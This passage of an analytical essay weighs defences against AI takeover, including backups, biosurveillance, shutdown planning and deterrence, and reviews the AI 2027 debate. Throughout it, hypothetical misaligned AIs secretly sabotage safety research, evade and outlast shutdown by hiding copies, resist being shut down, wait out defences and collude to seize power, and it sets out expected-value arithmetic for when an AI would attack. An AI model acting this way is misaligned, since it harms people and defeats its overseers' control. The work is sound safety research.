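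Formal verification still reduces the number of places where an attacker can find flaws. In ordinary software, mistakes can be anywhere in millions of lines of code. To get past a verified component, an attacker has to find a gap in the specification, an error in the hardware model or a weakness in the unverified programs around it. Defenders can concentrate on the same places. The benefit depends on how much unverified software remains, and in most organisations nearly all software is unverified.

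### Failures, delays and new science

Many safeguards that rely on physical limits have already failed against people. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on portable drives that people carried inside. Peterson and colleagues add that Stuxnet was among the most elite malware of its time, but once others understood it, less skilled attackers could reuse it. Criminal gangs may therefore eventually defeat safeguards that only governments can defeat today.

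Attacks like Stuxnet are a good reason to distrust disconnected networks, but they are weak evidence against the physical and mathematical limits themselves. Stuxnet crossed the gap on a portable drive, not as a signal, and nobody has read a message encrypted with a correctly used one-time pad by studying the intercepted text. Still, a disconnected network is secure only if the people around it also keep infected drives out, so defenders have to count human error as a weakness of the system. Against a superintelligence, it seems right to assume that any safeguard human attackers already defeat will fail, unless defenders have removed the particular weakness that let them in.

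The time needed to introduce better safeguards is a more serious problem. According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the techniques for largely secure computing since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which lets a program use only the files and devices it has specific permission to use. But a software industry worth trillions of dollars already relies on less secure designs. A small company has little reason to pay for more secure ones while attackers prefer bigger targets, and by the time it becomes a target, it can afford to manage its weaknesses instead of fixing them. Peterson and colleagues think a major breach would be more likely to increase spending on familiar methods that don't work than to change this, because untried methods look too risky in an emergency.

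They suggest building secure systems alongside the old ones, as personal computers developed alongside mainframes. Another model is building codes, under which owners reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate them for other reasons. Upgrading systems gradually would take many years, which is probably too slow for the whole internet if AI advances quickly, but less of a problem for a short list of critical systems. Peterson and colleagues put software for the American electric grid at the top of their list, citing an estimate from the insurer Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the grid could cost up to $1 trillion.

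Defences based on firm limits also have an advantage when time is short, because people can install them early and they should not become obsolete within a year, as a software patch may. A properly made one-time pad will hide its message from the AI of 2040 as well as it does from today's, provided that both copies of the pad stay secret.

New science can't help AIvan recover the word STAY from the ciphertext ZVLS alone, since the proof doesn't depend on how much physics AIvan knows. It might, however, give AIvan a new way to read the pad through a wall, or a weapon that requires no secret messages at all. The possibility of new science is therefore a weak objection to the claim that Alice's message is secure, but a very strong one to any claim that the world is secure, because no theorem lists all the ways of gaining power. Limits can protect particular things, and defenders still have to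 choose the right things to protect.

People may also weaken some of the limits themselves. An AI without robots depends on humans for physical work, which gives humans a chance to notice or refuse. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that this may change as robots, including self-driving vehicles and drones, spread. They describe a possible future in which a single software update could put millions of machines under the control of a hostile AI, which might be controlled by an enemy state or be misaligned and acting on its own.

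They recommend building robots for specialised tasks, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. But they find few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" restrictions that would preserve economic competitiveness. If robots turn out to be safe, a country that restricted them will have given up useful machines for nothing. Limiting an AI's physical reach may therefore be worthwhile without being a no-regrets measure.

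### What backups, patching and biosurveillance rest on

Offline backups come closest to resting on a physical limit. A remote attacker needs some physical path to the disk, and there are very few when the disk is disconnected and locked in a cupboard. But someone has to connect the disk to make each copy, and an attacker may be able to reach it then. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can reveal whether the copy has changed since it was made. This safeguard is computational, because it relies on the difficulty of constructing a different file with the same code. It also can't show that the original data were sound. Offline backups still depend on people keeping the cupboard locked and having clean machines on which to restore the copy.

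An ordinary patch closes one known hole and leaves the attacker free to look for others, so it does not rest on a physical or mathematical limit. Replacing a component with verified software gives a mathematical guarantee that the software meets its specification, provided the hardware behaves as modelled. People still have to write the specification, check that it covers what matters, and install the software.

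An epidemic needs a physical agent that reproduces and spreads, and biosurveillance can often find that agent's genetic material if it looks in the right place. If one in every million fragments in a sewage sample comes from a new virus, a laboratory that reads five million fragments at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of reading at least one from the virus. Recognising that fragment as dangerous is much harder, and a virus released in a city that doesn't test its sewage will not be in the sample. An AI might also alter the computers that carry the result or deceive the officials who receive it.

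## How a defence that would eventually fail can still help

Even if a superintelligence could eventually get past every safeguard humans build, hardening society might still delay a takeover, discourage the AI from trying, expose an attempt while people can still respond, or let people shut down the systems the AI relies on without the shutdown itself causing a disaster. These benefits depend on different assumptions, and some work against each other.

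### Delaying a takeover

An AI needs some minimum ability to take over, and hardening can raise that minimum. Suppose an AI plans to steal computing power by breaking into thousands of company servers. If most companies take six months to install security patches, the AI can use flaws that are already public. But if they install patches within days, it has to find new flaws itself, which takes more skill. AI keeps improving, so some system will eventually have that skill, but faster patching delays the point at which the plan could work.

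To estimate how much later, suppose AI ability doubles every D months and hardening multiplies the required ability by k. AI then needs log₂(k) extra doublings, so

delay = D × log₂(k).

If a defence makes the requirement four times as high (k = 4) and the doubling time is four months (D = 4), the delay is 4 × 2 = 8 months. Making the requirement sixteen times as high gives a delay of only 16 months. If AI begins to speed up its own development and D falls to two months, the fourfold increase gives a delay of four months.

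The four-month figure comes from measurements of task length. Researchers time how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long a task an AI can complete with a given reliability. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length was doubling roughly every four months. If we measure ability this way, k = 4 would mean that a takeover requires the AI to manage a project that takes four expert-years instead of one. But task length is a crude measure of the ability to take over, because an AI might handle very long programming projects and still be bad at winning allies. Nobody knows what k is for faster patching, and if it is only 1.1, the delay is a little over two weeks.

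Defenders also have to finish in time. If they complete the fourfold hardening when AI already has twice the ability that a takeover used to require, AI will reach the new requirement after one more doubling, which takes four months.

How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but can't disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures make this period longer. People could use it to have AI work on aligning its successors, forecast risks, or improve cybersecurity and disease surveillance. Carlsmith also finds the period frightening, because the countermeasures may be the only thing preventing these systems from taking over, and the same systems could make AI progress much faster. If companies spend the eight months only on building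 stronger AI, people get eight more months of ordinary life but very little added safety.

Governments could use the time to negotiate a slowdown. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. One of them puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it wins, 60 per cent if its rival wins and 10 per cent if neither rushes. It has reason to race if it expects its rival to, but it may prefer to go slowly if its rival will too. An agreement could then suit both countries, though they would need time to reach it and ways to check that the other was complying. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks even a temporary slowdown could make a significant difference. He warns that a slowdown could also backfire, for instance by concentrating power over AI or giving ground to authoritarian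 governments.

Delay is most useful against a rogue AI of limited ability, because people have longer to find it before it becomes stronger. It also helps against human misuse, since criminals have to wait for better tools. If a misaligned superintelligence has capable rivals, they can spend the extra months on defence. Vitalik Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors and air filters by then. Against an unrivalled superintelligence, delay helps only until the AI reaches the higher level of ability needed to overcome the hardened defences.

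### Discouraging an attempt

An AI with some chance of taking over might still decide not to try. Carlsmith treats this as a choice between the AI's best plan for seizing power and its best alternative, such as carrying on with its job. He compares the AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of success. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

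Leaving aside what the AI minds doing along the way, let p be its estimate of its chance of success. It values success at V, failure at F and its best alternative at B. It will try if

pV + (1 − p)F > B.

Suppose the AI plans to wipe the records of banks and hospitals, then offer to restore them in return for control of the power grid. It values success at 100, failure at 0 and its ordinary work at 40, so it will try only if its chance of success is above 0.4. Without offline backups, the chance is 0.6, and it goes ahead. If most victims could restore their own records from backups, the chance might be 0.3. The AI would then continue its ordinary work, so the backups would have prevented the attack without anyone having to use them.

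But if backups lower the chance of success only from 0.9 to 0.7, the AI still attacks. Even backups that lower it to 0.3 fail to deter the AI if it expects its developer to delete it next month and values its alternative at 5. Developers might be able to deter it in that case by also offering it something it wants. If they raised the value of cooperating from 5 to 35, the AI would attack without the backups but not with them. Carlsmith favours rewards of this kind and is wary, for moral and practical reasons, of threatening to punish AIs. Backups make success less likely without making failure worse, so they don't involve such a threat.

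Deterrence also requires the AI to doubt that it would succeed. With a 0.99 chance of success, the AI in the example would attack even if it valued failure at −100, because the attempt would still be worth 98 to it. As Carlsmith explains, an AI that can easily take over by many routes has little reason to think about failure, and it can choose a route that avoids anything it minds doing. Even a mild preference for having taken over is then enough to motivate an attempt.

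Hardening can make an AI less confident that a takeover would succeed, as well as lowering its actual chances. An AI can't rehearse taking over the whole world, and defenders may be able to close the predictable routes and leave only uncertain ones, such as persuading several people. An overconfident AI won't be deterred, but its attempt is more likely to fail. Deterrence doesn't work against an AI with a decisive advantage, because that AI is right to be confident.

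Deterrence can therefore work against an unrivalled superintelligence only before it has that advantage. Deterrence is more likely to work if the superintelligence has capable rivals, because it must take them into account too, unless they have agreed to join it. A limited rogue AI has good reason to doubt that it would succeed, but it may be too erratic to weigh the risks. Backups discourage human criminals who want a ransom more than those who only want to cause damage.

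### Exposing an attempt early

Defenders who can't prevent an attack may still notice it. Carlsmith points out that recognising a harmful action while it is happening is easier than anticipating and blocking every one. Suppose an AI has arranged for a laboratory to make an engineered virus, which leaks in one city, and infections double every four days. If hospitals would notice something odd at 16,000 infections, and sewage testing would detect the virus at 500, this biosurveillance gives people 20 extra days. Doctors can isolate patients sooner, and investigators can start tracing whoever ordered the DNA.

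An exposed attempt might also persuade people that the AI is misaligned. In a story in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an AI company has a misaligned model called CoCo-Q in March 2028. CoCo-Q wants to seize power but knows it would probably fail. It finds several security holes in its data centre but doesn't exploit them, because none is worth the risk of getting caught. The company's leaders have seen no major incident and reject calls to slow down. In December they deploy a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over.

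CoCo-Q was deterred, so nobody found out what it wanted. A clumsier AI that tried and failed might have given the company the evidence it needed. CoCo-Q also secretly sabotaged safety research, which made the months before CoCo-R less useful than they appeared. Redwood Research proposes paying such an AI to reveal its misalignment and stop the sabotage, perhaps through a foundation that would hold money for it. The AI would have to believe that humans would keep the bargain, which Redwood considers the main difficulty.

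Exposing an attack early helps most against human misuse and limited rogue AI, because people then have a realistic chance of stopping the attacker. Capable rival AIs could help by spotting plans that humans would miss, if they chose to report them. A superintelligence without rivals might reveal itself while preparing, but it could also release viruses at fifty airports on the same day, and 20 days' warning might then be too little.

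### Surviving a deliberate shutdown

After discovering a rogue AI, people might need to disconnect the networks, data centres or power stations that it depends on. Hospitals and food suppliers depend on them too. A hospital that keeps an offline copy of its records, clean computers to read them on and its own generator could treat patients through a week without the internet, whether the outage came from an attack by the AI or from the government's response to it.

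This preparation could change what the government decides. Suppose officials think there is a one in a thousand chance that a rogue AI will kill ten million people unless they shut down the national network, and that a shutdown would certainly stop it. The expected loss from doing nothing is 10,000 lives. If the shutdown would kill 20,000 people, they will probably leave the network on. If better preparation cuts the shutdown's death toll to 4,000, shutting the network down becomes the better choice.

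Gruetzemacher's framework for such decisions, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), first separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be "impossible". A response plan is no use in an impossible case, so people have to make changes beforehand that would make regaining control possible, even if still extremely costly. He divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones. An accidental incident might involve many AI systems competing for electricity faster than anyone can intervene, or a society that has come to depend on AI too heavily to agree to switch it off.

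Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings become unsafe. If the circuit-breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect. Adversarial incidents call for deliberate escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly drastic steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher grades both kinds of response by how much they disrupt infrastructure:

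| Class | Response to an adversarial incident | Response to an accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no disruption to critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, points where a human must approve |
| 1: substantial restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing |
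| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

He suggests using a class of response only when the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the response would cause. Class 2 might disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose power altogether. He thinks automatic circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm.

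Stopping the AI from operating freely doesn't get rid of it. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that has hidden pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the emergency is ending, the program reassembles the AI, with information about why its last attempt failed. People would therefore need to remove the threat before reconnecting everything, or replace the infrastructure. A long search would make the shutdown more harmful. He discusses using other AI to find the remnants, an idea from RAND's work on emergency countermeasures, but treats it as hypothetical.

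Gruetzemacher divides resilience into two forms. One, resilience to impossible scenarios, keeps containment possible however capable the AI becomes. It relies on the same physical and mathematical limits as Vermeer and Heitzenrater's safeguards. For instance, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from a system under human control. Power stations could have a manual shutdown that no hacker could bypass, and require two people on site to restart them. He also suggests monitoring the equipment used to make engineered organisms.

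Secure supplies of food and medicine, along with backup power, make society more resilient to containment measures, so the shutdown itself does less harm. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

He argues that the two forms together would deter a hostile AI by making a takeover harder to plan. Deterrence also depends on whether the AI believes humans would carry out a shutdown. If it knows hospitals would run out of medicine within days, it may reasonably expect officials to hesitate. The hospital's generator and offline records make the threat of a shutdown more credible. Deterrence applies only to adversarial incidents, since nobody can deter an accident.

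Gruetzemacher says that resilience work, unlike slowing AI development or solving alignment, is politically tractable and can begin immediately. That seems too optimistic for some of his proposals. By his own account, no state has acted on the research into emergency food, and requiring special hardware in every robot would affect an entire industry. Circuit-breakers for data centres look much easier to introduce.

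He admits several limits. The framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, although an official would need to be very sure before ordering a Class 2 shutdown. It also doesn't cover how to tell an adversarial incident from an accidental one in practice, and the boundaries between the classes are unclear. Class 1 measures assume that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, which may be false if it has spread to household devices. He also doesn't work out the international coordination that a widely distributed AI would require.

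Against a limited rogue AI, being able to survive a shutdown may be the most valuable of the four benefits, because the AI probably still needs data centres that people can find. The same preparations help when people misuse AI, since a hospital may have to disconnect itself to contain an attack. If a misaligned superintelligence has capable rivals, a general shutdown would also switch off the AI defending us, so officials would need to choose which systems to disconnect. A shutdown could stop a superintelligence without rivals only if it still depended on infrastructure that people controlled, and they acted before it secured its own.

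### An AI that can wait

A patient AI might avoid all of this by doing nothing suspicious until hardening no longer mattered. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an article from the philosophy publisher IAI, describes an effectively immortal AI to which decades may mean very little. Before striking, it would gather resources, earn trust and become part of everyday life. By then, people might have put it in charge of the power stations and of maintaining the backups.

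The best reply is that waiting is risky for the AI too. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, considers an AI that is still in training. Further training could change its goals, or its developer could replace it with a better model. From the AI's point of view, either could be as bad as a failed takeover. It would have to weigh how much waiting improves its chances of success against the risk of being changed or replaced before it acts.

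Suppose the AI has a 0.2 chance of success now and would have a 0.5 chance next year, but there is a 0.7 chance that its developer will retrain or replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance overall, so it does better by attacking now. Now suppose hardening lowers its present chance to 0.05 and next year's to 0.3. Waiting gives it a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance, so it waits. The AI can still wait out the defences, but its overall chance of takeover has fallen from 0.2 to 0.09, because in most cases its developer retrains or replaces it first.

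Replacing an early AI helps only if its successor doesn't want the same thing. Redwood Research lists ways the early AI might still get what it wants: the successor might have similar goals by default, reward the early AI for its help, or adopt the early AI's goals because that AI secretly influenced its training. Redwood doubts the last would be easy, since the AI developer's own researchers had failed to align the early AI while working openly.

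Some commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait* doubted that an AI would make this calculation. One expected some systems to break out early and others to wait, whether or not that was rational. Another replied that any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably behave quite rationally. Another objection was that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined has better options than a risky attack, and might pursue its goals without violence or deceit.

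The pressure that stops an AI from waiting can also make it harder to deter. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has little to lose, and Gruetzemacher warns that such systems may take significant risks even after hardening has removed the easiest routes. Rewards for cooperation could reduce this danger. But none of this helps once an AI has copies that nobody can retrain or delete. It then loses little by waiting, and people have to find it or keep improving their defences for as long as it exists.

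### False confidence

Visible preparations may lead people to take more risks with AI. Suppose hardening delays a takeover by eight months, but a company is reassured by this and skips ten months of safety work. The world would have been safer without the hardening. Officials might also mistake protection against ordinary criminals for protection against a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher shares this worry and argues that policymakers should not design these measures with only human attackers in mind.

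The best reply is to test the defences and specify what the tests cover. A hospital can disconnect its network for a day and see whether it can restore its records. A city can check whether its laboratory detects a harmless genetic marker in the sewage. Carlsmith suggests that if an AI would need five steps to escape, testers could attempt each one separately, so that success at any single step doesn't let the AI out. He adds that a failed attack by testers is limited evidence that the defences work, since a superintelligence might find a route they missed.

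The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience as an extra layer alongside technical safeguards, for cases where those safeguards fail. A company that treats resilience this way would do the same safety work before releasing a model whether or not hospitals had good backups. Competition will make that difficult, because a company under pressure to release its model has a reason to use the backups to justify doing less safety work.

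## The dispute over AI 2027

A defence is easier to judge once someone has described the attack. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in which misaligned AIs take over the world and kill nearly everyone by 2030. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain platform Ethereum, replied in July that people in such a world could defend themselves much better than the story suggests. Kokotajlo answered him in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, where several other researchers joined in.

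### How the scenario ends

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AIs do most of its research by autumn 2027. Some employees suspect that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. They are right, but their evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. (In an alternative ending, the committee slows down and humans stay in control.)

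Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 earns officials' trust by giving them excellent advice, and they let it into the government, the armed forces and a fast-growing network of robot factories. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and in 2029 the two AIs arrange a treaty to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, supposedly for the benefit of both countries. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen engineered diseases. They spread unnoticed and then kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

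In AI 2027, the AIs rarely have to break through defences, because people keep putting them in charge of those defences. OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity, and the older AIs that monitor Agent-5 are either obsolete or working with it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying extremely well, and they think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In December 2027 people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, but the officials who could order this are delighted with it.

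The final attack also requires a dozen new pathogens to reach almost everyone without setting off an alarm. This is a strong assumption about biosurveillance in a world that has already cured most diseases. It is more believable if Consensus-1 runs the laboratories, or if nobody is looking because the AI has seemed friendly for years. AI 2027 begins with two capable AIs on opposite sides, but they make a deal, and by the time of the attack the resulting superintelligence has no rival.

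### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin accepts the scenario's fast timeline for the sake of argument, although he expects a slower one. He points out that AI 2027 predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and finds it implausible that people with such medicine would be helpless against a virus. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction. He imagines the leading AI companies buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that nearly all the AIs inventing new medicines are working for the two misaligned projects.

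Buterin recommends defending against disease by filtering and ventilating indoor air and disinfecting it with ultraviolet light. He also recommends tests that detect infections within hours, genetic sequencing that picks up unknown viruses, and treatments that strengthen the immune system in general. People are already developing early versions of all of these.

He is also more optimistic than many experts about defending against hacking, as he admits. He expects an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug-finder to find plenty of bugs at first. But if similar tools are openly available, developers can run them before releasing software, leaving the attacker little to find. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates in carefully written code, but the chart comes from an AI-generated survey and is a weak basis for a forecast. He thinks bugs will persist where human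 intentions are too complicated to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive, although hospital software fits both descriptions.

Buterin adds that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a human, could not write secure code, then superintelligence must be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. This is a good argument about the AIs' ability, but they might be able to write secure code and choose not to.

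Buterin wants people to have their own loyal AIs that warn them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less intelligent. Getting such tools to everyone by 2027 would be very difficult, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. Kokotajlo replies that in his scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal. Apart from OpenBrain, only DeepCent could build a good enough AI for this, and its AI is misaligned too.

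Buterin says his defences against disease would protect more than a few hobbyists only under three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all buy their security systems from one supplier. He uses his arguments about hacking and persuasion to support the other two. The three conditions could easily fail together. If a country lets one misaligned AI run its police drones, repair its software and advise its ministers, it loses all three through a single mistake.

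### The disease arithmetic

To see how much Buterin's measures might achieve, we need the basic reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. If precautions bring this average below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If it stays above 1, the outbreak grows. Estimates of the basic reproduction number for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually run from 12 to 18.

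Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A pathogen with a reproduction number of 15 would then have an effective number of 15/18, or about 0.83. If 1,000 people caught it, they would infect about 833 others, who would infect about 694, and the outbreak would end after roughly 6,000 infections in total. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction. With a tenfold reduction, the effective number would be 1.5, and the outbreak would keep growing.

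Now suppose the measures cover only the places where 80% of transmission would otherwise happen. Offices, schools and trains have them, for example, but many homes don't. The number becomes

15 × (0.2 + 0.8/18) ≈ 3.7.

Starting from one case, the outbreak would pass a million new infections in its eleventh round instead of its sixth. The extra time is useful, but the measures no longer stop the disease. Better equipment in the same places would hardly help, because even if nobody caught the disease there, each case would still infect 15 × 0.2 = 3 people. To bring that number below 1, the eighteenfold reduction would have to cover nearly 99% of transmission.

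Partial coverage works much better against less contagious diseases. For a disease with a reproduction number of 3, roughly that of the original COVID-19 virus, the same 80% coverage lowers the number to about 0.73. So a city that could never stop an engineered super-measles might still prevent most natural pandemics.

The calculation assumes that people mix evenly and that the benefits of the three measures don't overlap. It also counts all three only in the covered places, although quarantine and immunity apply wherever a person goes. If only clean air were limited to 80% coverage, the number would be about 1.3. But quarantine helps only if the test detects the pathogen and people stay at home.

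An attacker can also infect many people directly. If Consensus-1 started by infecting 10 million people, an effective reproduction number of 0.83 would still lead to about 60 million infections. Buterin himself expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever we do. His calculation also leaves out insect-sized killer drones, which AI 2027 predicts by 2029.

### Whether a partial failure would deter an attack

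Buterin thinks defences could be worth having even if they would not win such a war. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if an attack had a high chance of at least partly failing.

This fits the scenario quite well, because Consensus-1 has an excellent alternative to attacking. It already runs most of the economy, and people keep giving it more land. Suppose it values continuing like this at 90, a successful attack at 100 and a failed attack at 0. It would then attack only if its chance of success were above 0.9. Air filters and sewage tests that cut that chance from 0.95 to 0.85 would deter it, even though an attack would probably still have succeeded.

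But Consensus-1's powerful position also lets it keep improving its chances, which is why it waits unusually long to attack in the story. The LessWrong commenter Viliam added that it could prepare several kinds of attack at once, so that people who had protected themselves against disease would face another kind. Defenders could then deter it only for as long as they kept up with its preparations.

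Kokotajlo agrees with part of Buterin's argument. He suspects that a real takeover would be much messier than the one he described, and more like a war. He and his co-authors kept the ending simple partly to save words. He also accepts that good defences might prevent a single devastating strike, but not that they would prevent defeat. He says France might protect its electricity grid from a superintelligent hacker and still have to fight an enormous army of robots and drones built in America and China.

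### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo's main objection in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* is that the misaligned AIs would themselves develop the defences. He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular plan for seizing power by force, and that a friendly superintelligence working with a rival company could prepare quickly enough, but in his scenario no such company is left. The alignment researcher Abram Demski similarly argues that if one defensive technology would block the takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

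Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might transform society, doubts that they could do this without giving themselves away. Suppose OpenBrain asks its AI for the 50 most promising ways to protect the world, and separately asks human experts for 50. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that isn't on the AI's list, this is some evidence that the AI is holding back. The company could then train the AI not to hold back, which might even remove its misalignment.

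Kokotajlo thinks such evidence would persuade almost nobody. He compares it to how the public views OpenAI. Many people would like the company to adopt rules that prevent it from gaining too much power, and outside experts could easily list ten good ones. He doubts that OpenAI follows any of them, yet people don't conclude that it is evil, because they disagree about which rules matter. Similarly, an AI could work enthusiastically on many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it.

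Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that this depends on how many people are pushing. A few charities have little influence over OpenAI, but the government and most of civil society together would have a lot. If everyone at OpenBrain wanted strong defences and ran Davidson's test, that could have a substantial effect on the AI. Kokotajlo conceded the point. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI while a few junior employees worry about it. Davidson thought it unlikely that OpenBrain would make the effort, and wasn't sure how much it would help.

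The dispute is less about whether people could catch sabotage than about whether the people in charge would look for it. Whether sabotage would be caught probably also depends on the defence. Engineers already understand air filters, and anyone with a particle counter can check whether one works, so an AI that designed bad ones would risk being caught. It could much more easily sabotage a system that designs a new vaccine within hours of an outbreak, because no human expert could say how well such a system ought to work.

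### Six months behind

Even an aligned AI might arrive too late. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be enough for the misaligned AI to win, because it could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or undermine their preparations. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects that the extra work to make an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

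Davidson replies that a six-month lag seems fine, because installing defences across the physical world and carrying out a takeover would both take years. The scenario's dates give him some support. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes about 30 months later, so a friendly superintelligence six months behind would have roughly two years to equip buildings and laboratories.

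However, six months is a very long time for AIs that think this fast. AI 2027 says the copies of Agent-5 do a century's worth of living and thinking in the first half of 2028. A follower could build filters almost as quickly as the leader builds factories, since both have to wait for concrete to set and lorries to arrive. It would struggle much more to anticipate a plan that the leader had spent a century on. A six-month delay therefore weakens defences that depend on guessing the attack more than it weakens those that work against many attacks, such as air filters.

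Defences also take time to build, which is a problem if defenders don't start. Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't read Buterin's essay, challenged the general hope that defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by other AIs, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences.

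Yudkowsky's examples show a lack of will more than a lack of ability, but a lack of will is also a serious problem for Buterin's plan. Clean indoor air doesn't require superintelligence, but most buildings still don't have it. Buterin admits that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. He relies on the scenario's extraordinary economic growth to make them cheap and quick. If people wait for that growth before they start, they will probably be depending on the AIs causing it.

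Buterin says his arguments become stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that a longer timeline leaves more time to develop and install defences.

### Whether a trustworthy rival exists

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what other AIs exist. Kokotajlo says he would accept Buterin's argument about advanced medicine if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. They therefore largely agree about what would happen in each case, but Kokotajlo expects power to become concentrated in misaligned AIs, while Buterin thinks people can still prevent this.

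Finnveden expects that if several powerful AIs are all misaligned, they will cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gain. Davidson asks why they wouldn't make a deal with humans instead. Only one would need to betray the others, and humans can offer it a contract that courts will enforce. Misaligned AIs planning to break the law have no courts to enforce their deals with each other, so they may have trouble trusting one another, much as revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win.

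Finnveden favours offering such deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if humans could save themselves by promising AIs a large share of all future resources, he thinks there is less than a 50% chance that humans would do so. Davidson replies that an AI might settle for much less if extra resources mattered less and less to it. Finnveden also expects AIs to become so capable that humans couldn't judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. Davidson eventually agreed that superintelligent AIs would be competent enough to pursue useful deals but that humans might not be.

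A rival AI therefore has to be trustworthy, recognisable as trustworthy, and close to the leader in ability. Lifland thought being able to tell in 2028 which AIs were aligned mattered more than being able to build an aligned one of roughly human ability. If officials can't tell, they may switch off a loyal AI because a hostile one accused it.

Some kinds of hardening depend more than others on a trustworthy rival to the hostile AI. Offline backups and sewage tests need no help from a superintelligence. Defenders do need a trustworthy rival to find flaws as fast as a superintelligence does, recognise a pathogen designed to avoid detection, or fight an army of robots. Hardening could also help such a rival survive. If a hostile AI can't easily hack the second-best company's data centres, that company is more likely to still exist when people need it.

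This is why Buterin warns against building one dominant AI and trusting it to stay aligned. Kokotajlo agrees about that danger and would prefer international rules on AI development. He disagrees, however, with Buterin's preference for making people harder to harm rather than hunting down attackers. He would share that preference if both were possible, but he points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks weaker AIs can perhaps be misaligned without disaster, but not the most powerful ones.

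### A second scenario with closer rivals

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story with different rivals from those in AI 2027. Two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them develops an aligned AI called Elara-3. Agent-4 also resists shutdown, which Kokotajlo now thinks is more realistic than its quiet defeat in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

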